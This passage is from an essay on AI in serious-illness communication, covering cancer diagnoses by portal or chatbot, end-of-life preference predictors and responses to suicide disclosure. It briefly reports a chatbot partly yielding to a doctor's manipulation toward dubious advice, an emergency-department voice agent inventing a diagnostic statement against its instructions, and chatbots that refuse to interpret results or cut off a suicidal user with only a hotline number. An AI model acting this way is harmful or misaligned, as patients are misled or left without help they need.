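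Biesecker and colleagues (2018) had 462 participants in a gene-sequencing study learn, from either a website or a counselor, which inherited conditions they carried. The website was non-inferior for both knowledge and distress. However, carriers of these conditions are usually healthy, and the news mainly concerns their children and other relatives.

A chatbot took over part of the counselor's job in the BRIDGE trial, which Kaphingst and colleagues reported in 2024. Among 3,073 primary care patients whose family history suggested a raised risk of cancer, those offered the chatbot and those offered a counselor had genetic testing at equivalent rates. This result doesn't show how people coped with bad news. The chatbot mainly educated people before the test, and a counselor still phoned those who turned out to have a harmful variant.

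These results apply only partly to a cancer diagnosis. Participants in these trials had agreed to genetic testing, usually after some preparation, and most received reassuring or minor results. An average over such a group can hide serious distress in the few who received bad news. A harmful variant also means a risk of future illness, and a person can take weeks to decide what to do about it, while someone with a new cancer may need to choose a treatment soon. The eREACH trial comes closer because it compared a website with a counselor for patients with advanced cancer, but those patients knew they were seriously ill before they received their genetic results.

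The trials are good evidence for using an AI to prepare patients for a test and to give them reassuring results, but only weak evidence for letting it tell patients they have cancer.

Studies of bad news given by telephone include more serious conditions. MDedge describes a systematic review, including four randomized trials, that found no difference in anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress between people who heard bad news by phone and people who heard it in person. Perhaps a doctor's physical presence matters less than how the doctor gives the news. But a doctor or other human was still on the phone, so the review cannot show that an AI would do as well.

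Professional guidance still favors seeing the person. *How to Make the Most of Conversations With Your Oncologist* (Attobrah, 2026) summarizes new advice from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which prefers video to a phone call because video makes listening and empathy easier. Patients can ask for a video or in-person visit when the conversation is likely to be important. But when a doctor told Reynolds face to face about his second cancer, 14 months after the first, he found it no easier to hear than the portal message, and he didn't know what to ask.

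### The doctor on the robot

In March 2019, a nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, brought a wheeled robot with a video screen to the bed of Ernest Quintana, who was 78 and had chronic lung disease. A doctor on the screen told him that his lungs were failing, that there was little left to do but keep him comfortable, and that he might not live to go home for hospice care. His granddaughter was alone with him. He had trouble hearing the doctor, so she had to repeat the news to him. He died soon afterward.

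His family accepted that a doctor might use a screen for ordinary updates, but objected to a hospital using one to tell a man he was dying. Kaiser Permanente expressed regret but said the video visit followed earlier in-person conversations with doctors and was not how the family first learned the diagnosis.

The speaker in this case was a human doctor, not an AI, and the family still felt that a machine had delivered the news. This suggests many families would object at least as strongly to an AI, however kind its words. But some of what went wrong was avoidable. Someone could have warned the granddaughter what the visit was about, and a nurse could have sat beside the bed and made sure the patient could hear.

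A hospital that knows a patient has cancer can choose to have a clinician call her, and it would be wrong to give that job to an AI merely because it is cheaper or the clinic is busy. The case for an AI is much stronger if the patient has asked for the fastest possible answer and understands that an AI will give it. If she has already read the result in her patient portal, the AI is helping her understand the news rather than breaking it.

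### Explaining results and coaching doctors

Many patients already use chatbots to interpret their results. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, a 2026 interview study, found that patients gave chatbots screenshots of their reports after seeing a result but before hearing from a clinician. Flinn (2026), in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*, describes tools that explain cancer results and track care, none of which regulators have cleared.

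In *No Patient Should Learn of Stage IV Cancer From a Portal Notification*, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano describes a woman who learned of her diagnosis that way and then turned to ChatGPT, which she said was sympathetic. Cordovano is glad that patients have such help when no doctor or nurse is available, but she calls failing to notify a patient of a cancer diagnosis "inexcusable". Both judgments seem right, and the clinic still has a duty to call even if a chatbot explains the diagnosis well.

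How an AI explains a result can also influence what the patient decides. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, gave GPT-4 the case of a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer and had it write conversations in four styles. In the "paternalistic" style, the doctor pressed her to have a mastectomy (removal of the whole breast). In the "deliberative" style, with the same medical facts, the doctor asked what she valued and then suggested a lumpectomy (removal of only the tumor and a margin around it) followed by radiation.

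Zohny and colleagues think this flexibility could let patients choose how a doctor or an AI talks to them, but they warn that a persuasive model could manipulate patients or reinforce their biases. GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so the exercise shows that a model can imitate four kinds of doctor but doesn't show whether any of them would help a real patient. On the night of a diagnosis, an AI should probably explain the options without recommending one, because the patient's surgeon will know things that aren't in the report.

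AI can also help the doctor who has to break the news. McCollom and Tsang describe "virtual patients", simulations that emergency doctors have used to practice giving bad news. A doctor can start clumsily and try again without hurting anyone. This use avoids most objections to AI in these conversations, because the patient still hears the news from a human. As with the SPIKES evidence generally, the weakness is that a doctor who does well in a simulation may not do as well with a patient who is crying.

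McCollom and Tsang also warn that patients may arrive with false information that a language model has made up. A doctor who knows what the patient has read can correct it early. With the patient's permission, the AI that explained the report could tell the doctor what she understands, what she has asked, and what she has said she doesn't want to know. Much of the perception and invitation steps would then be done before the call, though a careful doctor would still check.

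### A pathology report on a Friday night

Suppose the woman with the biopsy report asks the chatbot, "So I have cancer?" Her surgeon's office is closed until Monday. The chatbot could refuse to interpret the report, explain everything in it, or answer her question, ask what else she wants to know, and arrange a call.

She has already read the words "invasive carcinoma", so if the chatbot refused to interpret the report and told her to speak to her doctor, it would withhold only the explanation. She would probably search the internet instead, as nearly half of the patients diagnosed by portal did in the UT Southwestern survey. She might also take the refusal as a sign that the news is even worse than she feared. Refusing makes sense only for the parts of the report that the chatbot can't read reliably, and it should say which parts those are.

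Explaining everything treats her as an adult with a right to her own information. The chatbot would say yes, then go through the tumor's type and grade, the laboratory markers, the likely treatments and the survival rates. Some people want this much detail. Reynolds spent two weeks looking up every phrase in his record. But this woman has asked one question, and she may not want a survival rate at ten at night. It could also mislead her, because survival depends heavily on how far a cancer has spread, and a biopsy alone usually can't show that.

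The better reply starts with a direct answer, because she asked whether she has cancer and answering with another question would be evasive. The chatbot could say, "Yes, the report says there is cancer in the sample. I'm so sorry." It could add that the report doesn't show whether the cancer has spread, and that her surgeon will probably order more tests before recommending treatment. Then it could ask whether she wants to go through the rest now or another day, and whether anyone is with her. If she wants every detail, it should tell her.

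A hospital's own tool could tell the surgeon's team that she has seen the result, book the first call on Monday, and tell her the time before she goes to bed. Knowing when someone will call removes some of the uncertainty. The tool could also offer to connect her with the nurse on duty that night. A new symptom such as heavy bleeding would need urgent care whatever she preferred.

A general chatbot can't book anything with a patient's surgeon, but it can help her find the hospital's after-hours number, write a message asking for a call first thing on Monday, and list her questions. It shouldn't suggest that a call is coming when she has only sent a message.

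Reynolds's pathology report came with a suicide hotline number. He would have preferred a 24-hour hotline or live chat with clinicians who could explain what a result meant. Few clinics offer that on a Friday night, which makes the Monday appointment more important. On Monday morning, the hospital's tool should check that someone has called the patient and alert the clinic if nobody has.

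## What part may an AI play in end-of-life decisions?

End-of-life conversations can involve making decisions as well as learning facts such as a biopsy result. For example, a son whose father has been on a ventilator since a stroke has to help make a decision that the doctors will act on. An AI could contribute to such a decision in four ways: by prompting a clinician to raise the subject, by helping a patient prepare, by predicting what a patient who can no longer speak would want, or by holding the conversation itself. The evidence is strongest for prompting clinicians, where the AI never speaks to the patient.

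### Prompting the clinician

A serious-illness conversation is a structured goals-of-care conversation in which the clinician asks what the patient understands about the illness and what matters most to them. Most people with cancer die without one on record, partly because doctors are too optimistic. Oncologists recognize fewer than half of patients in their last 6 to 12 months of life, as Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) note in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*.

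Their randomized trial tested a remedy at nine University of Pennsylvania oncology clinics, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. An algorithm used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email comparing how many conversations they and their colleagues had held, and a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of each visit, a text message reminded clinicians to consider the conversation, unless they had opted out. All the clinics began with usual care and switched to the new system in random order. Clinicians recorded conversations at 15.2% of visits with high-risk patients under the new system, compared with 3.6% under usual care.

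Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, studied 20,506 patients over 40 weeks and found that the gain lasted, with conversation rates of 13.5% with the nudges and 3.4% without them. Among patients who died, 7.5% of those in the nudge group had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% under usual care. Hospice enrollment, intensive care in the last month and deaths in hospital did not change significantly, and the researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

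It is unclear how much of the gain came from the algorithm. Conversations also became more common with patients it had not flagged, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits, perhaps because the weekly comparison with colleagues kept the subject in doctors' minds. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, credited the increase mainly to "a small number of physicians who really bought into the intervention". Even with the reminders, about six in seven visits by high-risk patients had no recorded conversation.

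The algorithm was also often wrong about who would die. By the end of the follow-up, 35% of the flagged patients had died, and 44% of all deaths were among patients it had not flagged. False flags do little harm, because a conversation about values can help at any stage of cancer, but missed patients are a greater concern. *Enhancing serious illness communication using artificial intelligence* reports that critics worry choosing patients by predicted mortality alone could spread existing biases. They suggest also looking for functional decline, distress and strain on caregivers.

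Later trials prompted patients as well as clinicians. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports a trial of 4,450 patients that found a marginal improvement when both received prompts. Cancer Health reports another trial, run from 2022 to 2024 with 1,051 patients, in which prompting both raised the odds of a recorded conversation within 60 days by 79%. Patients may be easier to talk to when they have had time to think about the questions.

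### Helping the patient prepare

In advance care planning, people work out what care they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves, and often record it in an advance directive. AI research in this area has mostly addressed which patients to approach. Arioz, Allsop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*, reviewed 41 studies, of which 39 dealt with identifying patients and only 10 with starting the discussion.

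For *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) first observed how human teams handle end-of-life consultations at a hospital in Taiwan, where a doctor, a nurse and a social worker meet patients together with their families. A social worker recalled a patient who said nothing during the consultation and then chose to receive every treatment. The patient's shocked relatives kept asking questions afterward and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, so the patient had to sign a new directive.

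The researchers then built a website with three AI assistants. One interviews users about their values, another answers questions from a database that doctors have checked, and the third explains the consequences of each choice, including costs and the work for caregivers. Twelve people tried the site with and without the assistants. With the assistants, users explored their values more, learned more and felt more confident in their decisions, and 92% preferred that version. A study of 12 people can't show whether anyone later received the care they wanted. The silent patient also illustrates a weakness of planning alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can ask follow-up questions, but no relatives are in the room to object that an answer sounds wrong.

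Preparation is more useful when it leads to a conversation with a clinician. *Evaluation of a Novel Goals-of-Care Discussion Priming Tool (MyCare)* tested an interactive questionnaire, not a chatbot, with 25 seriously ill hospital patients. It took a median of 32 minutes, and the patients' answers went to their doctors. Nineteen patients found it helped them understand what mattered most to them. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*, plan a pilot in Hong Kong in which relatives of nursing-home residents will use a chatbot and consult a nurse. They chose relatives because older Chinese adults often leave these decisions to their children.

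For people with early dementia, the time for planning is short. *Impact of a virtual nurse-led Early paLlIative Care IntervenTion (ELICIT)*, a trial with 200 older adults, found that few had completed an advance directive at the start and that this hardly changed among those who received usual care. A chatbot could start the discussion while a patient can still take part and correct it. This is probably the best use of conversational AI in end-of-life care.

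A planning tool would still need to be checked for bias. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias in a substantial proportion of GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to expose it, on subjects including pain relief and where patients would prefer to die. Newer models may do better, but a tool that inferred a patient's wishes from their ethnicity or age would defeat its own purpose.

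### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

The son at the bedside can no longer ask his father to plan ahead. In many countries, he is supposed to make a substituted judgment rather than choose what he himself would prefer. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains this as working out what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances, and then doing that.

Relatives are only moderately good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. To measure their accuracy, researchers ask patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imaginary scenarios, then ask each surrogate separately to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports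 that surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 72%. They were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about scenarios involving dementia, compared with about 50% for random guesses on yes-or-no questions.

*I Wish I Knew* reports that discussing a patient's wishes beforehand may not make surrogates significantly more accurate at predicting them, though it makes surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study that linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy.

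In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which preferences, then use an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that the patient would want a particular treatment.

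Critics objected that a man's age and religion are not his reasons for wanting or refusing a ventilator. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed training a language model further on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records or interview answers (*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, 2024). The group had not finished testing a prototype by April 2026, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

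*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. The best of its three models was 70.6% accurate, and all three did better than the participants' own partners. This success is real but limited, because whether someone wants CPR is a single yes-or-no question. If two-thirds of a population wanted CPR, always predicting "yes" would be 67% accurate.

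A language model scored higher in a much smaller test. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to decide about CPR for them in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. However, they had just told it what they wanted, which a patient who collapses at work will not have done.

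All these tests rely on what people say while they can still decide. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was correct, and preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Better data cannot fully solve that problem, whether a machine or a relative makes the prediction.

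### Should a prediction carry any authority?

The main philosophical objection is that guessing a patient's wishes correctly is not enough. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who also worked on the Swiss predictor, have argued that respecting autonomy requires understanding the patient's own reasons, which someone learns by knowing the person. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows his reasons. They add that a model could point to evidence, such as a 1990 email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

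That reply is persuasive only if people can check the email. Language models sometimes make things up, and an invented quotation attributed to a dying man could end his life or prolong it against his will. Any such tool should show the surrogate and the doctors the original document and its date.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma for the personalized predictor. If the patient left relevant evidence, it seems people could use that evidence directly. If the patient left none, a model trained on holiday photos and work emails has little relevant information to learn from. The dilemma is strong, but a daughter cannot read 30 years of her father's emails overnight. An AI could find the few that bear on his wishes and leave the judgment to her. This would keep much of the predictor's benefit without requiring anyone to trust a percentage estimate of what he would want.

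Even an accurate prediction doesn't settle who should decide when the surrogate disagrees with it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but surrogates wanted to keep control over how treatment decisions were made. The other five would not use one because they had decided based on what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. Some surrogates also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

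Racial bias is a reasonable concern. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects mistrust of medicine and cultural differences. A model could learn this pattern and wrongly predict that a Black patient would not want such an order.

Earp and colleagues mostly see the predictor as one source of information alongside surrogates and clinicians. They also argue that it could ease a surrogate's burden and greatly improve care for patients who have no surrogate. Six of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For patients in this position, a prediction that is right 70% of the time may be better than a stranger's guess. It is not good enough to overrule a daughter who knows her father, and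 a doctor should still make the decision and take responsibility for it.

### Holding the conversation

Jonathan Chen, a doctor and computer scientist at Stanford, tested whether a chatbot could counsel a patient's relative about end-of-life care. Chen had recently counseled a woman about a plan to place a feeding tube in her husband, who had advancing dementia. In Stanford Medicine's *Who's training whom?*, he describes the conflict between avoiding a procedure unlikely to help and the instinct to always continue treatment. He asked the chatbot to act as a clinician and played the worried relative himself, as Handler (2024) recounts in *Can AI Deliver Compassion?*

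An award notice from the Association of American Medical Colleges, *“Who’s training whom” by Jonathan Chen*, describes the results of Chen's experiment with a chatbot as "surprisingly positive, tipping over to disconcerting". When Chen tried to manipulate the chatbot into giving dubious medical advice, it resisted, but not completely. He was a doctor playing a part, so the experiment doesn't show how the man's actual wife would have felt. Kolata (2026), in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, reports that Chen now practices feeding-tube conversations with a chatbot, playing the patient and then the doctor, before he talks to the actual patient.

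A newer study, *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026), involved real patients. The researchers built a voice agent for emergency departments, where doctors often have to decide whether to use a breathing tube without knowing what the patient values. The agent asks five questions, including what a good day looks like and what would matter most if time became short. It is instructed not to say anything about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment.

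The study included 55 patients with an average age of 74. Forty-nine completed the conversation, which took four and a half minutes on average, and 46 found it acceptable. On a five-point scale of how heard and understood they felt, patients rated the agent 4.25 and their doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The study had no comparison group, and 35 of the patients qualified by age alone rather than serious illness.

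The agent once invented a diagnostic statement, despite its instructions. When several seriously ill patients became tearful, it replied with phrases such as "I completely understand", which clinicians learn to avoid because they cannot know how the patient feels. Research staff stayed with every patient, and a doctor trained in these conversations was available if anyone became distressed. The study therefore supports using an AI for a short, supervised conversation about values, but not leaving it alone with a dying patient.

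Another risk is that a chatbot might recommend a choice. The son asked, "What would you do?" *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four language models clinical cases with and without a statement of the patient's values, and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how aggressive their recommended treatment was. Without stated values, the models differed in how aggressively they recommended treating patients, and adding those values changed their advice by different amounts. The answer the son gets could depend on which chatbot he opens.

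A better reply would tell the son that the doctors need to know what his father would choose, not what the son would want for himself. The chatbot could ask whether his father ever talked about a friend's illness, or what he refused to give up as he got older. It could then help the son write down the remark about machines, his doubts about it, and his questions for tomorrow, such as how likely his father is to breathe or speak again. It should also use plain words. In *Can ChatGPT Help General Practitioners Become Acquainted with Conversations About Dying?*, GPT-4o wrote a conversation with a dying patient that followed nearly all of a recommended model but never used the word "death" or "dying".

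### What the AI must leave to people

Before anyone acts on a patient's choice, a clinician has to judge whether the patient has decision-making capacity, which means being able to understand the relevant information, see that it applies to them, reason about the options and express a choice. Capacity applies to a particular decision and can come and go, so a patient who is delirious in the morning may be able to decide by evening. A fluent message is weak evidence of capacity, because a chatbot can't be sure who typed it. The AI can detect that a patient has contradicted himself or forgotten what he just heard, and ask a clinician to assess him. Rahman and colleagues enrolled only patients with the capacity to consent, and checked with the treating clinician before the agent said anything.

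Consent and refusal also have to be given to a person. A patient who tells a chatbot to stop his ventilator has left evidence of what he wants, but his doctors still have to confirm that he means it and understands what will happen. An advance directive may need a signature and witnesses to be binding, depending on the country or state. Even a valid directive often fails to address the patient's actual situation (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*).

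After a patient says what she wants, somebody has to write the medical order. If she has told a chatbot that she doesn't want CPR but her chart has no order, the staff will probably start CPR when her heart stops. This gap exists without AI too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A hospital's tool should therefore send the doctor what the patient said, and keep reminding the doctor until he or she has either written an order or explained to the patient why not.

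Families may also need a mediator. Suppose the son's sister is certain that their father would want to continue treatment. A chatbot that talks only to the son gets only his side, and if the sister consults another, each may arrive at the hospital with a better-rehearsed argument. A palliative care doctor or social worker can meet with them together, ask each what they remember, and explain that neither of them is choosing to let their father die. An AI could help each of them prepare for that meeting, but it should not try to settle the dispute.

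### Stopping treatment, assisted dying and suicide

The hardest handoff arises when a seriously ill patient says she wants to die. For example, a 71-year-old woman who has dialysis three times a week might write to her clinic's AI at nine in the evening, "I'm tired of all this. I want it to be over." She may want to stop dialysis or ask about assisted dying where it is legal, or she may be thinking of suicide. The AI should acknowledge how tired she is and then ask directly which she means.

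| | Stopping treatment | Lawful assisted dying | Suicidality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she might answer | "No more dialysis. I want to be at home." | "I've read that it's legal here. How do I ask?" | "I've been thinking about killing myself." |
| Who should take over | Her kidney doctor or the palliative team | Her doctor, or one who is willing to discuss it | A clinician or counselor trained in suicide risk |
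| How soon | Before her next session, or that night if she is in pain | Within days, or sooner if she is suffering badly | Immediately |
| What that person must find out | Whether she has capacity, knows what stopping means, and has pain or depression that could be treated | What lies behind the request, and whether she meets the legal conditions | How much danger she is in, and what would keep her safe tonight |

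In the United States and many other countries, an adult with capacity may refuse any treatment, including one that keeps her alive. If she then dies, the law generally attributes her death to the illness. Assisted dying is legal in fewer places, and the conditions differ widely. Oregon limits it to adults with capacity whom two doctors expect to die within six months, and its law states that such a death is not suicide. Canada does not require death to be near. A chatbot can explain the local rules and help a patient write to her doctor, but only clinicians can decide whether she qualifies.

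Suppose the AI gives the same crisis response to any mention of wanting to die. If a patient says she wants to stop dialysis, it sends her a suicide helpline number. The counselor who answers has no access to her records and can't change her treatment. If the AI alerts emergency services, they may take her to the hospital she was hoping to avoid. Either way, she may decide it isn't safe to mention stopping, and keep going to sessions she no longer wants. If she asks about assisted dying, the AI treats a lawful request as a symptom and doesn't answer her question.

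The opposite mistake, assuming that any very sick person has good reason to die, is more dangerous because the AI could miss a suicidal crisis. Seriously ill people can be depressed, in pain that a doctor could relieve, or afraid of burdening their children, and a wish to die may fade when someone deals with the cause. Many disabled people also rightly object when others find their suicidal thoughts more understandable than anyone else's. The AI should consider a patient's illness when deciding whom to bring in, but should never give a suicidal statement lower priority because of it.

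She could mean more than one of these things. A woman who has calmly decided to stop dialysis may still have a night when she thinks of suicide. If she discloses suicidal thoughts, or her meaning is still unclear after the AI asks, the AI should treat the conversation as a possible crisis and get a human to her immediately. With her permission, it should tell that person about her illness and her wish to stop treatment, so that safety planning doesn't turn into an argument for more dialysis.

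If a patient says clearly that she only wants to stop dialysis, and that she is comfortable and not thinking of suicide, nobody needs to send an ambulance. But if she is due for dialysis at seven the next morning, the AI should page the on-call kidney doctor that night so that someone can talk to her before the driver arrives.

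## What should an AI do when someone discloses suicidal thoughts?

Clinicians follow a fairly settled routine when a patient discloses suicidal thoughts. Much of it is asking questions and recording the answers, which an AI can do. The rest needs a person who can act and take responsibility.

### What clinicians do

A clinician first asks the patient directly whether he is thinking of killing himself. If he says yes, she asks whether he has a plan, intends to carry it out, has the means to do so, and has attempted suicide before. Many clinicians use the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which has five levels of suicidal thinking. Level 1 is a wish to be dead, level 2 is general thoughts of suicide, and levels 4 and 5 involve some intent to act.

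If the person can safely go home, they and the clinician write a safety plan together. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* lists its six parts: warning signs, ways to cope alone, people who can provide distraction, friends or relatives to ask for help, professional services, and ways to make the person's surroundings safer. Stanley and Brown (2017), in *The Safety Plan Intervention*, stress that besides helping to fill in the form, the clinician listens to the story of the crisis, explains how to follow the steps, and checks on the person later.

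Making the surroundings safer means putting whatever the patient has thought of using out of reach, often with a relative's help. Suicide is often impulsive, as the psychiatrist Thomas Insel points out in *Chatbot Safety*, so a delay can give the impulse time to pass. The clinician then connects the patient to treatment and follows up. Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) keep phoning veterans after an emergency visit until they are engaged in mental health care, according to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*.

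Safety plans have largely replaced the "no-suicide contract", in which a patient promised not to attempt suicide. The review article *Safety Planning* reports no evidence that these contracts work and warns that patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. An AI should not ask for such a promise.

### Does asking about suicide make it more likely?

Research does not support the idea that asking about suicide can encourage it, though *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* reports that many professionals believe this. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, pooled 18 studies in which researchers asked people about suicide or showed them related material. Participants' suicidal thoughts decreased very slightly (*g* = −0.13, where 0.2 counts as small),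 and their odds of suicidal behavior were 29% lower. Thoughts decreased nearly twice as much in adolescents as in adults.

Suicidal thoughts can ease with time whether or not anyone asks about them, so a more useful test of whether asking does harm is to compare people who were asked with people who were not. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier, in *What's the harm in asking?*, combined eight such comparisons and found that asking had no significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-harm or distress, although they want more trials with a low risk of bias. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) covered 13 articles and also found no significant harm. Even frequent questions seem safe. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* describes a study that asked people about suicidal thoughts and other symptoms five times a day for a week and found no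 reaction to the questions, even among people who had recently attempted suicide.

These participants had agreed to take part in research, and a chatbot that asks clumsily or out of nowhere might do worse. But people often don't volunteer suicidal thoughts. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* found that a language-based assessment detected need for support significantly better when it included an explicit question about suicidality. An AI should therefore ask when it has a reason to, but it should not treat "no" as proof of safety. According to Insel, most people who die by suicide deny intent when a clinician asks.

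### The evidence for safety plans and follow-up calls

The best-known results come from programs that combined a safety plan with phone calls. At five VA emergency departments, 1,186 patients made a plan and then received an average of 3.7 calls, NEJM Journal Watch reports. Over six months, their rate of suicidal behavior was 45% lower than that of 454 patients at four other departments. The researchers picked the comparison departments retrospectively rather than assigning departments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

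A randomized trial has since found a similar effect in a group at very high risk. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) followed 655 people for a year after their release from two US jails. When recruited, they had attempted suicide in the past month or had suicidal thoughts with intent. One group made a safety plan with a clinician, who then phoned them up to eight times, while the other received only monitoring and emergency referrals. The safety-plan group had 55% fewer suicide attempts and 42% fewer suicide events, which included attempts, preparations and related hospital stays (1.82 per person per year, compared with 3.11).

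However, just over half of each group had at least one event. The benefit came mainly from fewer repeated events among people who had many. In the safety-plan group, 3.5% had ten or more events, compared with 8.6% of the other group.

ED-SAFE, a trial with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight hospitals, combined screening with safety planning and calls. Brown University (2017) reported that the combination lowered the relative risk of a new attempt by 20% and the total number of attempts by 30%. Screening every patient did not by itself reduce attempts, according to AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency. Similarly, an AI that detects suicidal thoughts will probably do little good unless somebody then helps the person.

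Nuij and colleagues (2021), in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, pooled studies of safety plans and similar interventions. Patients who received one were 43% less likely to engage in suicidal behavior (a relative risk of 0.57), but their suicidal thoughts did not change significantly. Clinicians had to treat 16 patients to prevent one from engaging in suicidal behavior. That number depends on how high the risk was to begin with:

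number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (risk without a plan × (1 − relative risk))

If 16 plans prevent one case, that implies a starting risk of about 14.5%. If the starting risk were only 1% and the relative effect stayed the same, it would take 233 plans to prevent one case. A chatbot could easily draft that many, but a clinic would struggle to make the calls that go with them.

The psychiatrist Allan House (2022), in a letter also titled *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, considers that review too optimistic. He points to publication bias and to unclear definitions of suicidal behavior in some of the studies. If a study counted only self-harm with suicidal intent, someone had to judge the intent, and could be biased. He finds safety planning "tempting to support on grounds of common sense" but thinks it needs better studies.

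*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) found that a wider range of short interventions lowered the odds of another attempt by 28% across 23 trials, but could not determine whether they brought more people into treatment. Few trials are large enough to measure deaths. *Strategies to prevent death by suicide* (2017) found that only the World Health Organization's brief intervention with follow-up contact significantly reduced deaths, lowering the odds of suicide by 80% in three trials with 2,028 people.

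The evidence for safety planning is much weaker in young people. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital, although the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias. Involving the family may help. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes a trial of a family program that included safety planning, in which 92% of the young patients received follow-up care, compared with 76% under usual care.

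Patients in the VA program, the jail trial and ED-SAFE received both a safety plan and follow-up calls, so the results can't show which mattered more. Humans provided both. None of these studies tested a plan written with a chatbot and no calls afterward.

### Which steps an AI can take

| Step | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide | The AI | The question is simple, and research has found no harm in asking |
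| Ask about plan, intent, means and past attempts | The AI, until a human arrives | The answers show how fast the person needs a human, who should then check them |
| Write a safety plan | The AI can start a draft; a clinician should finish it | A rough list may help tonight, but the trials tested plans made with trained people |
| Make the surroundings safer | The AI can suggest it until a human arrives | The AI can't check that anyone has done it |
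| Connect the person to care | The AI, with a human at the other end | It can book an appointment or stay while the person calls |
| Follow up | The AI can send reminders; a human should call | The evidence is for calls from people |
| Decide that the person is safe without further help | A human only | Someone must answer for the decision |
| Send emergency help against the person's wishes | A human only | A mistake can do serious harm |

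When the AI asks about means, it only needs to know whether the person has access to what they would use and whether they can put it out of reach. It should not discuss how any method works, even if the person says the information would help them stay safe.

### Giving a number and ending the conversation

When someone discloses suicidal thoughts, some AI systems give a helpline number and refuse to say more. A company may prefer this because the AI has less chance to say something dangerous. But Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis, and point out that telling a person to call 988 is not a safety plan.

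*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, describes turning to a chatbot as a way of seeking help. If the man with the job application admits that he sometimes thinks of ending his life and the chatbot replies with only a crisis line number, the conversation stops just when he has asked for help. He may conclude that his thoughts are too shocking to discuss and keep them to himself next time.

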